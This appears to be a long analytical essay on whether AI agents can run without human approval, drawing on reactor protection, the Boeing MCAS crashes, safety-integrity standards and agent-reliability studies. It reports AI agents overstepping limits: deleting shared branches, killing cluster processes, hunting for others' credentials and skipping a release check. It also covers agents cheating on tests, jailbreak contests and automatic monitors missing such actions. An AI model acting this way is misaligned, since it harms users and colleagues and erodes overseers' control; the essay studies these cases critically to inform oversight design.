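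Waiting for a person's approval can reduce how much work gets done. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. An automatic check now reviews each action the agent requests, so users no longer have to approve them one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who have adopted it, users of the mode produce about 25% more code changes. The keenest users may have switched first, so the mode probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Even if it does, producing more code is a benefit to weigh against the risks, which is different from preventing a harm that no person could stop in time.

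Some agent tasks have deadlines that nobody chose. If malicious software is spreading through a company's network, an agent may have seconds to disconnect an infected computer. That deadline can justify letting the agent disconnect the computer without approval, but not letting it redesign the network's security rules overnight, since that can wait until morning. Competition creates less clear cases. An agent buying concert tickets has to be quick because other buyers are quick, but its user could approve a seat and a maximum price in advance. Competitors can also slow down together, as when stock exchanges halt trading to give people time to think.

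An agent's own speed can also create an emergency. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Once commands like these start running, a person may well be too slow to stop them. In such cases, the argument from speed supports an automatic check that stops the agent, because such a check is much more like a protective relay than the agent is.

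### People who have time and still miss the danger

Human inattention gives defenders of unsupervised agents a better argument than speed does. In the braking model, *r* can be low because the driver has no time or because the driver isn't paying attention. If people approve whatever an agent proposes, giving them more time won't help much, and their approval is mostly a formality.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded what the tester did. Approving the command had no real effect.

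Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected just six that the check had allowed. By subtraction, 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing as a second check.

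People also got worse during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check didn't decline. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve because there is so much of it. Fatigue fits the decline, but it can't explain all the misses, because reviewers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

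Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files, and developers guarding their own work might do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that moderate changes in either direction wouldn't reverse the result, but the exact human figure probably doesn't apply to other workplaces.

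Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of single permission requests, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks altogether, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automatic check is no check rather than careful human review. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and a model graded the harm.

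However, users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of those rejections are surely about taste or scope, not danger, but people evidently do read and push back when decisions are few and large enough to understand. Both figures come from the same product, so the way it asks for approval may matter a good deal.

### How overseeing agents wears people down

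Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents are badly designed for the people who oversee them. Mitchell and Ghosh have also argued, with others, that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, yet in this paper they and Passi concede most of what critics say about human review. They sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

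As they describe it, a user has to do the task while judging whether each step is safe, keeping track of a long plan, and reading text that the agent produces faster than anyone can review it. People under this load take shortcuts and tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Over months, they also lose practice at the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for the machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

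Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, one specific to AI. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train their models on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make agents better at getting approval without making them better at the task. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened. It is a position paper, and its evidence about agents includes many self-reports, although the older research on automation is much more extensive.

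Their remedy is better-designed oversight, and they list many ways to provide it:

- The user writes down a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a unit of work and presents the changes together, so that the user can judge related actions at once.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Employers schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.
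- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

Anthropic's experiment in effect planted an error, and its results suggest which of these remedies might help most. Breaks could at best restore reviewers to their early performance of only about 17%. Reviewing larger units of work looks more promising, given how often users reject plans. But an agent's actions can differ from its plan, and Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers wrongly treated the two as the same. So a user who approves the plan still needs something to check the individual actions.

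Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. This is their reply to people who expect the problem to fade as users learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues are less certain that people will welcome the remedies. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that force them to think harder, and monitoring how attentively employees review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance.

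### Better checking or no checking

The case against human reviewers is strong, at least for those who approve single commands all day. But like the case for automatic cooling in a reactor, it is about performance, so it only supports replacing them with something that performs better. In Anthropic's study, which compared two ways of supervising an agent, that was another check. Poor results for one way are a reason to use the other or improve both. They can't justify letting the agent's commands run unchecked, which would have stopped none of the 1,053.

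The NRC faced a similar choice over plant operators. In 1982, its staff assumed that operators under stress fail once in 100 demands. The industry responded by trying to reduce those failures with better training, simulators that matched each plant, and emergency procedures based on symptoms, which let operators respond to instrument readings before they knew the cause. Because plants had already made these changes, the NRC imposed no new requirements when it closed Item B-17 in 2000.

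Manheim and Homewood put the burden on whoever deploys the system to show that its supervision is sufficient for the risks. Having a person in the loop doesn't meet that burden, and Anthropic's results make it hard to claim otherwise. An automatic check has to meet the same burden. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, because its check doesn't eliminate the risk. The check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands also did a much narrower task than the agent, since it only judged commands that something else had proposed.

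## Narrow tasks and decisions made in advance

People who reject the precedent argument often say that a relay is narrow and that engineers specified its behaviour in advance. A machine can have either of these features without the other. A task is narrow when the machine has few inputs and few possible actions. It is pre-specified when people decided beforehand what the machine will do for every input. A thermostat that learns a household's habits is narrow, since it only turns the heating on and off, but nobody decided in advance that the heating should start at 6:40 on Tuesdays. Tax software isn't narrow, because it takes in thousands of figures, but it produces every line by following a rule that someone wrote down.

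### A decision that fits in a table

The two-out-of-four vote in a reactor's protection system has both features. For any one quantity, such as coolant pressure, each of the four channels either has reached its limit or hasn't. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and a short table covers all of them:

| Channels that have reached the limit | Number of combinations | What the system does |
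|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Lets the reactor run |
| One | 4 | Lets the reactor run |
| Two | 6 | Trips the reactor |
| Three | 4 | Trips the reactor |
| Four | 1 | Trips the reactor |

Eleven of the 16 combinations of channel signals trip the reactor. If technicians bypass one channel for testing, eight combinations remain, and four of them cause a trip. An engineer can review every combination before the plant starts up and object to any of them, so people have made the decision in advance.

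This is practical only because the task is narrow. Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so a machine with 40 inputs would have more than a trillion combinations. Designers of larger systems write general rules instead, and those rules can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

A fixed response counts as a decision made in advance only if a person chose it. A defender of agents might object that a language model is pre-specified too, since the same input should always produce the same output if its developers switch off the randomness in its word selection. But nobody chose those outputs, and nobody could read through them beforehand to see whether they were acceptable.

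### What "clean up old branches" leaves open

General-purpose agents often "take previously undefined actions", as Mitchell and colleagues put it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident at the company in which a user asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code. Some exist only on a programmer's own computer, and others are on a shared server where colleagues may be using them. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern to pick some out, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

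The request leaves unclear which computer the user meant, how old a branch must be to count as old, and what should happen to unfinished work. The user could have settled all this by asking the agent to delete local branches that nobody had touched for 90 days and whose changes were already in the main version. But an instruction that precise is almost a short script, and people use agents largely to avoid spelling such things out, so agents are useful partly because they can act on requests that leave gaps.

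Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. Another agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check.

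The user who wanted a job cancelled presumably had a particular job in mind, so the agent could have asked which one. The user whose agent went looking for credentials had probably never considered whether it should, so the agent had no earlier decision to carry out or misread.

Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but it takes more initiative than the user would approve of. Anthropic distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy. Understanding the goal better might not prevent overeager actions, because the agent already knows what the user wants but misjudges what it is allowed to do to achieve it. The examples come from a log of misbehaviour, so they show that agents act this way but not how often.

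Even a second model has trouble working out afterwards what the user decided. Anthropic's automatic check treats everything an agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When Anthropic ran it on 52 real overeager actions, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. When one user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, the check treated this as permission for a forced update that can overwrite a project's history, although the user may never have decided whether to allow one.

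### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a more exact test of whether people control the relay or the agent than asking who made its decisions. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that such control was necessary but nobody had worked out in detail what it meant. They argue that having a person present isn't enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They also reject the view that a person must start each action. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

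Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, the system's actions would differ to match. The paper gives the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It was tracking the background instead of the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

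Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and its possible effects, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

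A reactor trip does well on both conditions. The engineers want to shut the reactor down when the fuel or the coolant system is in danger, and high pressure is a good sign of that. The equipment doesn't respond to any other reason. It would shut the reactor down even if a nearby hospital badly needed the electricity, as the engineers intended. Designers can also arrange a machine's surroundings so that fewer reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists but might remain under control if it has a separate lane. A protection system does well on tracing because the engineers who write its design basis know what it will do and that they will have to answer for it.

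A general-purpose agent can respond to far more reasons than a relay can. If the user mentions that a colleague is still working on one of the branches, the agent will probably leave that branch alone. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and the agent that tried to delete shared branches had not checked whether anyone still needed them.

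Tracing is harder to satisfy because the user, who knows what is in the branches, may not know what the agent will do with a vague request. The developer understands how the agent tends to behave but has never seen the branches. This gap is much like the one between the programmers and the commanders. A company could close it by training particular employees to understand the agent and making them responsible for what it does, but typing a request into an agent doesn't by itself give anyone control over what follows.

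### Land mines

A land mine is even simpler than a reactor trip. It has one input, the weight pressing on it, and one action, and its table would have two rows. But it goes off under a soldier or a child alike, and it keeps working after the war ends. So a machine can be narrow and completely specified in advance and still be indiscriminate.

The mine and the reactor differ in how well the trigger fits the purpose. High coolant pressure is a good sign that a reactor is in trouble, but weight on a footpath is a very poor sign that an enemy is there. If soldiers bury a mine to stop enemy troops and a farmer steps on it, the mine explodes even though their reason for burying it does not apply to the farmer.

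But if the soldiers wanted to make the valley deadly for everyone, the mine would do exactly what they intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander carries out an unlawful attack using a weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. On their account, such control is necessary but not sufficient for a machine to behave acceptably. A pre-specified machine will carry out the decision people made in advance even if that decision was cruel or careless.

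### MCAS and the faulty sensor

Well-meaning engineers can also specify the wrong thing. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), this made the pilots' control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft approached a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which restored the required feel by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was protective only in a loose sense, because it was meant to correct the aircraft's handling near a stall.

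MCAS, an automated flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was narrow. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and could only move the stabiliser.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first of two crashes. In October 2018, according to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), maintenance staff replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read about 21 degrees wrong. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Their written report did not mention the stall warning, which had continued throughout the flight, or that they had switched off the motor.

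The aircraft took off again the next morning as Flight 610, with the same sensor. A stall warning began as the nose lifted off the runway. About five minutes later, with the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with the electric trim switch. But in the original design, releasing that switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again from wherever the stabiliser then was.

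The flight recorder logged more than 20 of these activations in the last six and a half minutes. The captain countered them for most of that time, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's corrections were too small, so the stabiliser moved further each time. About a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after similar faulty readings, killing 157.

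KNKT names nine contributing factors, including poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. Several concern decisions that Boeing made years earlier:

- Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so the rules didn't require its most rigorous failure analysis.
- Its assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.
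- Its simulator tests for that assessment never let MCAS move the stabiliser as far as the software allowed.
- The flight manuals and pilot training didn't mention MCAS.

Tracing failed here much as in the example of the programmers and commanders. The pilots were responsible for the aircraft but had no way to understand this part of it. Boeing's engineers understood that part but relied on the pilots to correct its errors.

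The MCAS software followed its rule. A table can specify a machine's response to every reading, but it can't ensure that the readings are correct. The reactor's vote guards against a single false reading, and the FAA required comparable protection before it let the 737 MAX fly again. MCAS now compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it stops while the pilots can still counter it with the control column alone. These changes made the rule much better but left the function about as narrow as before.

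Having a written specification of MCAS did help after the crashes. Investigators could identify the rule that made the system activate repeatedly, and Boeing could replace that rule on every aircraft. If an agent deletes the wrong branches, its developers have no such rule to correct. They can retrain the model or add a guard, but they then have to test whether the change worked.

### Judgment where the rules run out

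Defenders of agents can draw the opposite lesson from MCAS. Its rule failed in a situation that the designers hadn't considered. KNKT notes that the cockpit instruments showed the nose roughly level and the speed fairly high, which didn't fit a stall. A system that understood what MCAS was for might have detected the contradiction and stopped pushing the nose down. That would be an improvement under the tracking condition. A fixed threshold serves its designers' reasons only while the measured quantity indicates the danger, but an agent that understood those reasons could act on them in cases that nobody had foreseen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves allow that highly autonomous weapons might one day remain under meaningful human control.

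Current models understand purposes well enough to make this argument worth taking seriously. But the MCAS case supports it less than it appears to, because comparing two sensors would have dealt with the faulty reading without any understanding of purpose. Anthropic's incidents also show that an agent can understand the purpose of a task and still choose means that the user would have refused. If an agent may set aside a rule whenever it thinks the purpose requires it, it can do so even when it has misjudged the purpose. The agent that skipped the check on a software release may well have seen the check as an obstacle to what the user wanted.

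Yet people trust doctors and pilots to decide when a rule no longer fits. The crew on the flight before the crash had no training on MCAS, but they saw that the stabiliser was moving by itself, applied the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely. A defender of autonomy could ask why society should not accept the same open-ended judgment from an agent that judges equally well.

This argument, like Palmer's comparison between an agent and an employee, relies on a different precedent from the relay. Society accepts pilots because of their training, licensing and liability. According to KNKT's report, the captain of Flight 610 held an airline pilot's licence with a Boeing 737 rating and had flown the type for more than 5,000 hours. He had also passed a medical examination and a proficiency check in the month of the crash. Doctors go through a comparable process, and a negligent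 doctor can be sued or lose the right to practise.

These arrangements often fail. The first officer's training records showed difficulties with handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist. Both problems reappeared on the last flight, and KNKT concluded that the airline's remedial training hadn't worked. But examiners had at least looked for such weaknesses and recorded them, and the airline had a duty to act on them.

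Agents could have similar arrangements, such as tests for each kind of task, permissions that widen as an agent builds a good record, and a company that pays for any damage. Someone would have to create these and show that they work for software. Tests designed for people may not be enough, because they leave out what examiners can take for granted in people. For example, a flying examiner doesn't check whether a pilot who is locked out of a computer would search the office for a colleague's password.

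Professional licences are also narrower than the comparison suggests. The captain's rating covered the Boeing 737 and didn't entitle him to fly an Airbus or treat patients. Nobody had specified his every decision in advance, but examiners had tested him in the aircraft he was going to fly. A defender of unsupervised agents who used this argument would have to justify them for one kind of work at a time.

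## Verification: showing that a machine will act correctly

A plant may go ten years without needing its protective equipment to act. Engineers cannot wait that long to find out whether the equipment works, so they gather evidence beforehand.

### From a hazard to a tested machine

Engineers at a chemical plant begin with a hazard analysis, going through the plant part by part and asking what could fail, how often and with what result. Suppose they find that the cooling will fail about once in ten years and that the rising pressure would then burst a vessel. The owner and the regulator will tolerate a burst no more than once in 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown can meet that limit if it fails no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed.

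Engineers specify in writing what the protective equipment must do. For example, it might have to close the feed valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 12 bar, and fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. The chance that it fails to act when needed is called the function's probability of failure on demand, so the limit here is 1 in 5,000.

Most industries outside aviation and medicine can work from an international standard for this, IEC 61508. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, explains what was new about it in the late 1990s. Engineers had previously tried to find everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it. Under IEC 61508 they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. For functions that rarely have to act, the standard defines four safety integrity levels:

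| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 |

One in 5,000 is 0.0002, so the plant needs a level 3 function. These figures cover only missed actions, so a shutdown system that stopped a healthy plant every week could still reach level 4.

Equipment that rarely has to act can fail without anyone noticing. If the valve seizes, the plant runs normally until the valve has to close. Technicians therefore run periodic proof tests, in which they simulate a demand and check the whole function from sensor to valve. Suppose hidden failures happen about once in 100 years. With a test every year, a failure stays hidden for six months on average, so the function is out of action about 0.5% of the time and meets level 2. With a test every five years, it is out of action about 2.5% of the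 time and meets only level 1.

Adding a second, independent channel greatly reduces the calculated chance of failure. If either channel can shut off the feed, the plant misses a demand only when both are out of action. With yearly tests, the chance of that is about 1 in 30,000, which is level 4. But suppose one failure in twenty disables both channels, perhaps because a technician entered the same wrong setting twice or a flood reached both cabinets. Those shared failures alone raise the chance to about 1 in 4,000. The pair then does not meet the target of 1 in 5,000, and the engineers would have to test more often or put a different kind of sensor in the second channel.

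All this evidence describes the machine as it was when tested. Under change control, anyone who wants to alter a setting or install new software must write the change down, work out what it could affect, have someone else review it and repeat the relevant tests.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the engineers simulate *n* independent demands and the machine handles every one. If its true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record, they set that chance to 5%:

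(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean trials, meaning trials without a failure, engineers can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because a worse machine would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A single failure raises the number of trials they need to about 4,700. Showing that a function meets level 1 takes about 30 clean trials, and each higher level takes ten times as many as the one below it, up to 30,000 for level 4.

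That much testing is a lot of work for a valve but manageable for software, which testers can run automatically. Stricter targets can take too long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this target fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

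Testers can fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement, but this can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

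Butler and Finelli's results show that testing takes far less time for a program that seldom has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is over a million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but about 16 months for one that receives one input a day. Most protective functions are closer to the second case. Butler and Finelli warn, though, that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to judge whether each answer is right.

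*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar limit by asking how much failure-free operation should change someone's beliefs about a program. If a program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and its assessors know almost nothing else about it, they can give it only about an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failure. Evidence about the program's design and the quality of its engineering can increase their confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could do so enough to establish extremely low failure rates for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

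Littlewood and Strigini observe that developers don't usually supply a rigorous demonstration of reliability for software in the most critical roles, and a defender of agents could fairly point out that society uses such software anyway. But the developers of a flight-control program have a written requirement for each function, code that reviewers can read line by line, and tests that they can trace back to the requirements. These are imperfect substitutes for a statistical demonstration, as MCAS showed. Much less of this is available for an agent that works out its own steps, so the case for it has to rely more on testing, which is the weaker kind of evidence at low failure rates.

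### Small errors in long tasks

A reactor trip is over in seconds, while an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one job. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete only about 37% of 1,000-step jobs without an error. To complete 90% of them, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 9,500 per step. By the 3/*n* rule, its developers would need to observe more than 28,000 steps without an error to show that it had reached that rate.

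The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, and neither is quite true of agents. An agent often notices that a command has failed and tries another, and a clumsy web search only wastes time. The 37% is therefore too pessimistic an estimate of how often a coding agent's finished work is sound. It applies better to steps that can't be undone, such as payments and sent emails.

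Errors also tend to cluster. If the agent makes no errors on nine kinds of job but gets 1% of its steps wrong on a tenth, and all ten are equally common, its average error rate is still 0.1%. It now completes 90% of jobs without an error, but almost never completes the tenth kind. Users who only need the other nine kinds of job would find it excellent, and so would testers whose trials happened to leave out the tenth.

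### Why the calculation fails for agents

The 3/*n* rule only works if the trials resemble the demands that the machine will meet later. This is easy for a pressure trip, since the machine measures one quantity and technicians can simulate any value of it. An agent's input includes the user's request and every web page, email and error message that it reads while working. Nobody can list every possible input, so testers have to take a sample. If they draw 3,000 tasks from last year's customer requests and the agent handles them all, they learn something about how it handles requests like those, but much less about how it will act when a customer later connects it to a payroll system.

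Developers also replace their models every few months. A new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. No engineer can read through the changes to see which tests to repeat, so strict change control would require repeating all the trials for every version. Companies can keep using an old version while they test the new one, but they go without the improvements in the meantime, and the supplier may eventually withdraw the old version.

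Redundancy also provides less assurance for AI agents. Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that programs written by separate teams fail independently, and two copies of one language model have far more in common than two such programs. If an ambiguous instruction causes an error in one copy, it will probably cause the same error in the other. A company running thousands of copies could have them all make the same mistake at about the same time.

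The faults a relay handles are typically accidental, such as lightning strikes, but an attacker can deliberately try one wording after another until an agent obeys. The security startup Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with Britain's AI Security Institute in which participants tried to make agents built on 22 language models misbehave. They succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. If every attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would need only about 20 for an even chance of success. Newer models may well resist better, but an average over past attacks can't bound the success rate of a new one. Protective equipment can be sabotaged too, although a relay that reads only current and voltage gives an attacker fewer ways in than an agent that reads email.

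A passed test may not even show that the agent did the task. A pressure switch can also pass a badly designed test, but it can't search for the answers as an agent can. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of agents' test runs for cheating and confirmed cases by human review. In some, the agent had found information that the testers didn't mean it to have and that it would not have had in real use.

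Agents have an advantage over relays in that a popular agent may complete more tasks in a day than a shutdown system will face in its lifetime. Its developers could therefore measure its failure rate in actual use, much as operators of driverless cars compare their crashes with those of human drivers. This would largely solve the problem of unrepresentative trials, as long as the model and its tasks stayed fairly constant. It would also require someone to recognise the failures, which can be harder than noticing a car crash because an invented figure in a report may go unnoticed for months.

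### What researchers have measured

Experiments on AI agents have mostly reported how often the agents succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead borrowed questions from aviation and nuclear engineering. They asked whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it still works after small changes, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

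The Princeton University group tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several stages. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the requests, changed the format of the data and made the agent's tools fail at random.

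Their measure of consistency is separate from ability. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *q* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*q* − 1)² for that task. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. One that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, because its user can't tell whether the next attempt will succeed.

Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The researchers switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words where the settings allowed it, but results still varied, so in practice the same input doesn't reliably give the same output. One reason is that rounding can differ when a server handles many requests at once.

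Agents coped well when their tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Recent models stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at separating their successes from their failures. This matters for autonomy because an agent that could detect when it was likely to fail could stop and ask. The newest models broke the airline's rules least often, and most violations were not severe. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

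Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability needs separate attention and that agents working alone should meet a higher standard than those whose work a person reviews. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable without supervision.

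The study used only two sets of tasks, with one supporting program for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. Companies have since released stronger models. The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to certify an agent. A perfect record on all 165 GAIA tasks would give an upper bound of about 1.8% on the failure rate, enough for level 1 but not level 2. The airline set had only 26 tasks, so even with a perfect record the bound would be about 11%, too high for level 1. Repeating each task five times helps little, because the repeats are not independent samples of what customers might ask.

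The test used 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answers in the marking scheme and ambiguous instructions. People who test a pressure trip know the right response to every reading. The right response to an airline refund request seems harder to specify, since the people who wrote the tasks got it wrong or left it unclear almost half the time.

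### Learned systems in safety standards and law

Older standards give limited help to engineers who want to use machine learning in a protective function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, which covers software, lists artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against this use at safety integrity level 1 and marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Developers may still use it at those levels if they justify the choice and the assessor agrees. The entry is evidence that engineers were cautious about AI, but it predates large language models and concerns a different use, so it is not a ruling on agents.

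ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first class under existing safety standards. The second class needs additional methods, but developers can identify which properties the system must have and how to show that it has them. For the third, nobody yet knows how to do this. A small model that recognises a dangerous vibration in a pump might belong to the second class. A general-purpose agent that can freely choose its tools looks much more like the third, at least until someone restricts what it can do.

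The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, lets manufacturers certify many kinds of machinery themselves. It permits safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, but an independent body must assess them. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this requirement covers a model that its developers train once and then freeze.

In December 2025, nine government agencies in seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, led the work. The agencies concluded that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, mainly because the models may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and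 can present invented information as fact.

The agencies don't oppose AI in industry, and they describe uses such as predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and language models for business tasks. Where AI does control equipment, they recommend limiting what it can do without a person involved and including a way to return the process to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that operators set performance thresholds in advance for switching back.

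Models have improved since the agencies wrote this, and a judgement made about reliability in 2025 may not stay true. Some of their other concerns depend less on how capable the model is. Even a better model could become less accurate as the plant around it changes, and auditors could still struggle to establish why it made a decision.

### Power-grid relays fail too

Defenders of agents can reply that critics are demanding a standard that accepted machines don't meet. Protective relays on the power grid, for example, regularly fail to act correctly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada. Its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations of protection systems in 2024, or 5.6%. Regional figures for 2025 are similar. The rate was 6.0% in Texas, according to Texas RE's *2025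 Assessment of Reliability Performance* (2026), and 4.3% in western North America in the last three months of the year, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

The 5.6% misoperation rate includes false actions as well as missed ones, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. Treating the rate as a probability of failure on demand would put these relays at only level 1, but they may still be very good at disconnecting a faulty line.

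The grid can tolerate both kinds of error because its designers expected them. They plan for the loss of any single major line, so one unnecessary trip seldom cuts off customers. When a relay misses a fault, a second relay on the same line may catch it. If it doesn't, relays at neighbouring substations disconnect a larger area after a fraction of a second. This may cut power to more customers, but it stops the fault from damaging more equipment.

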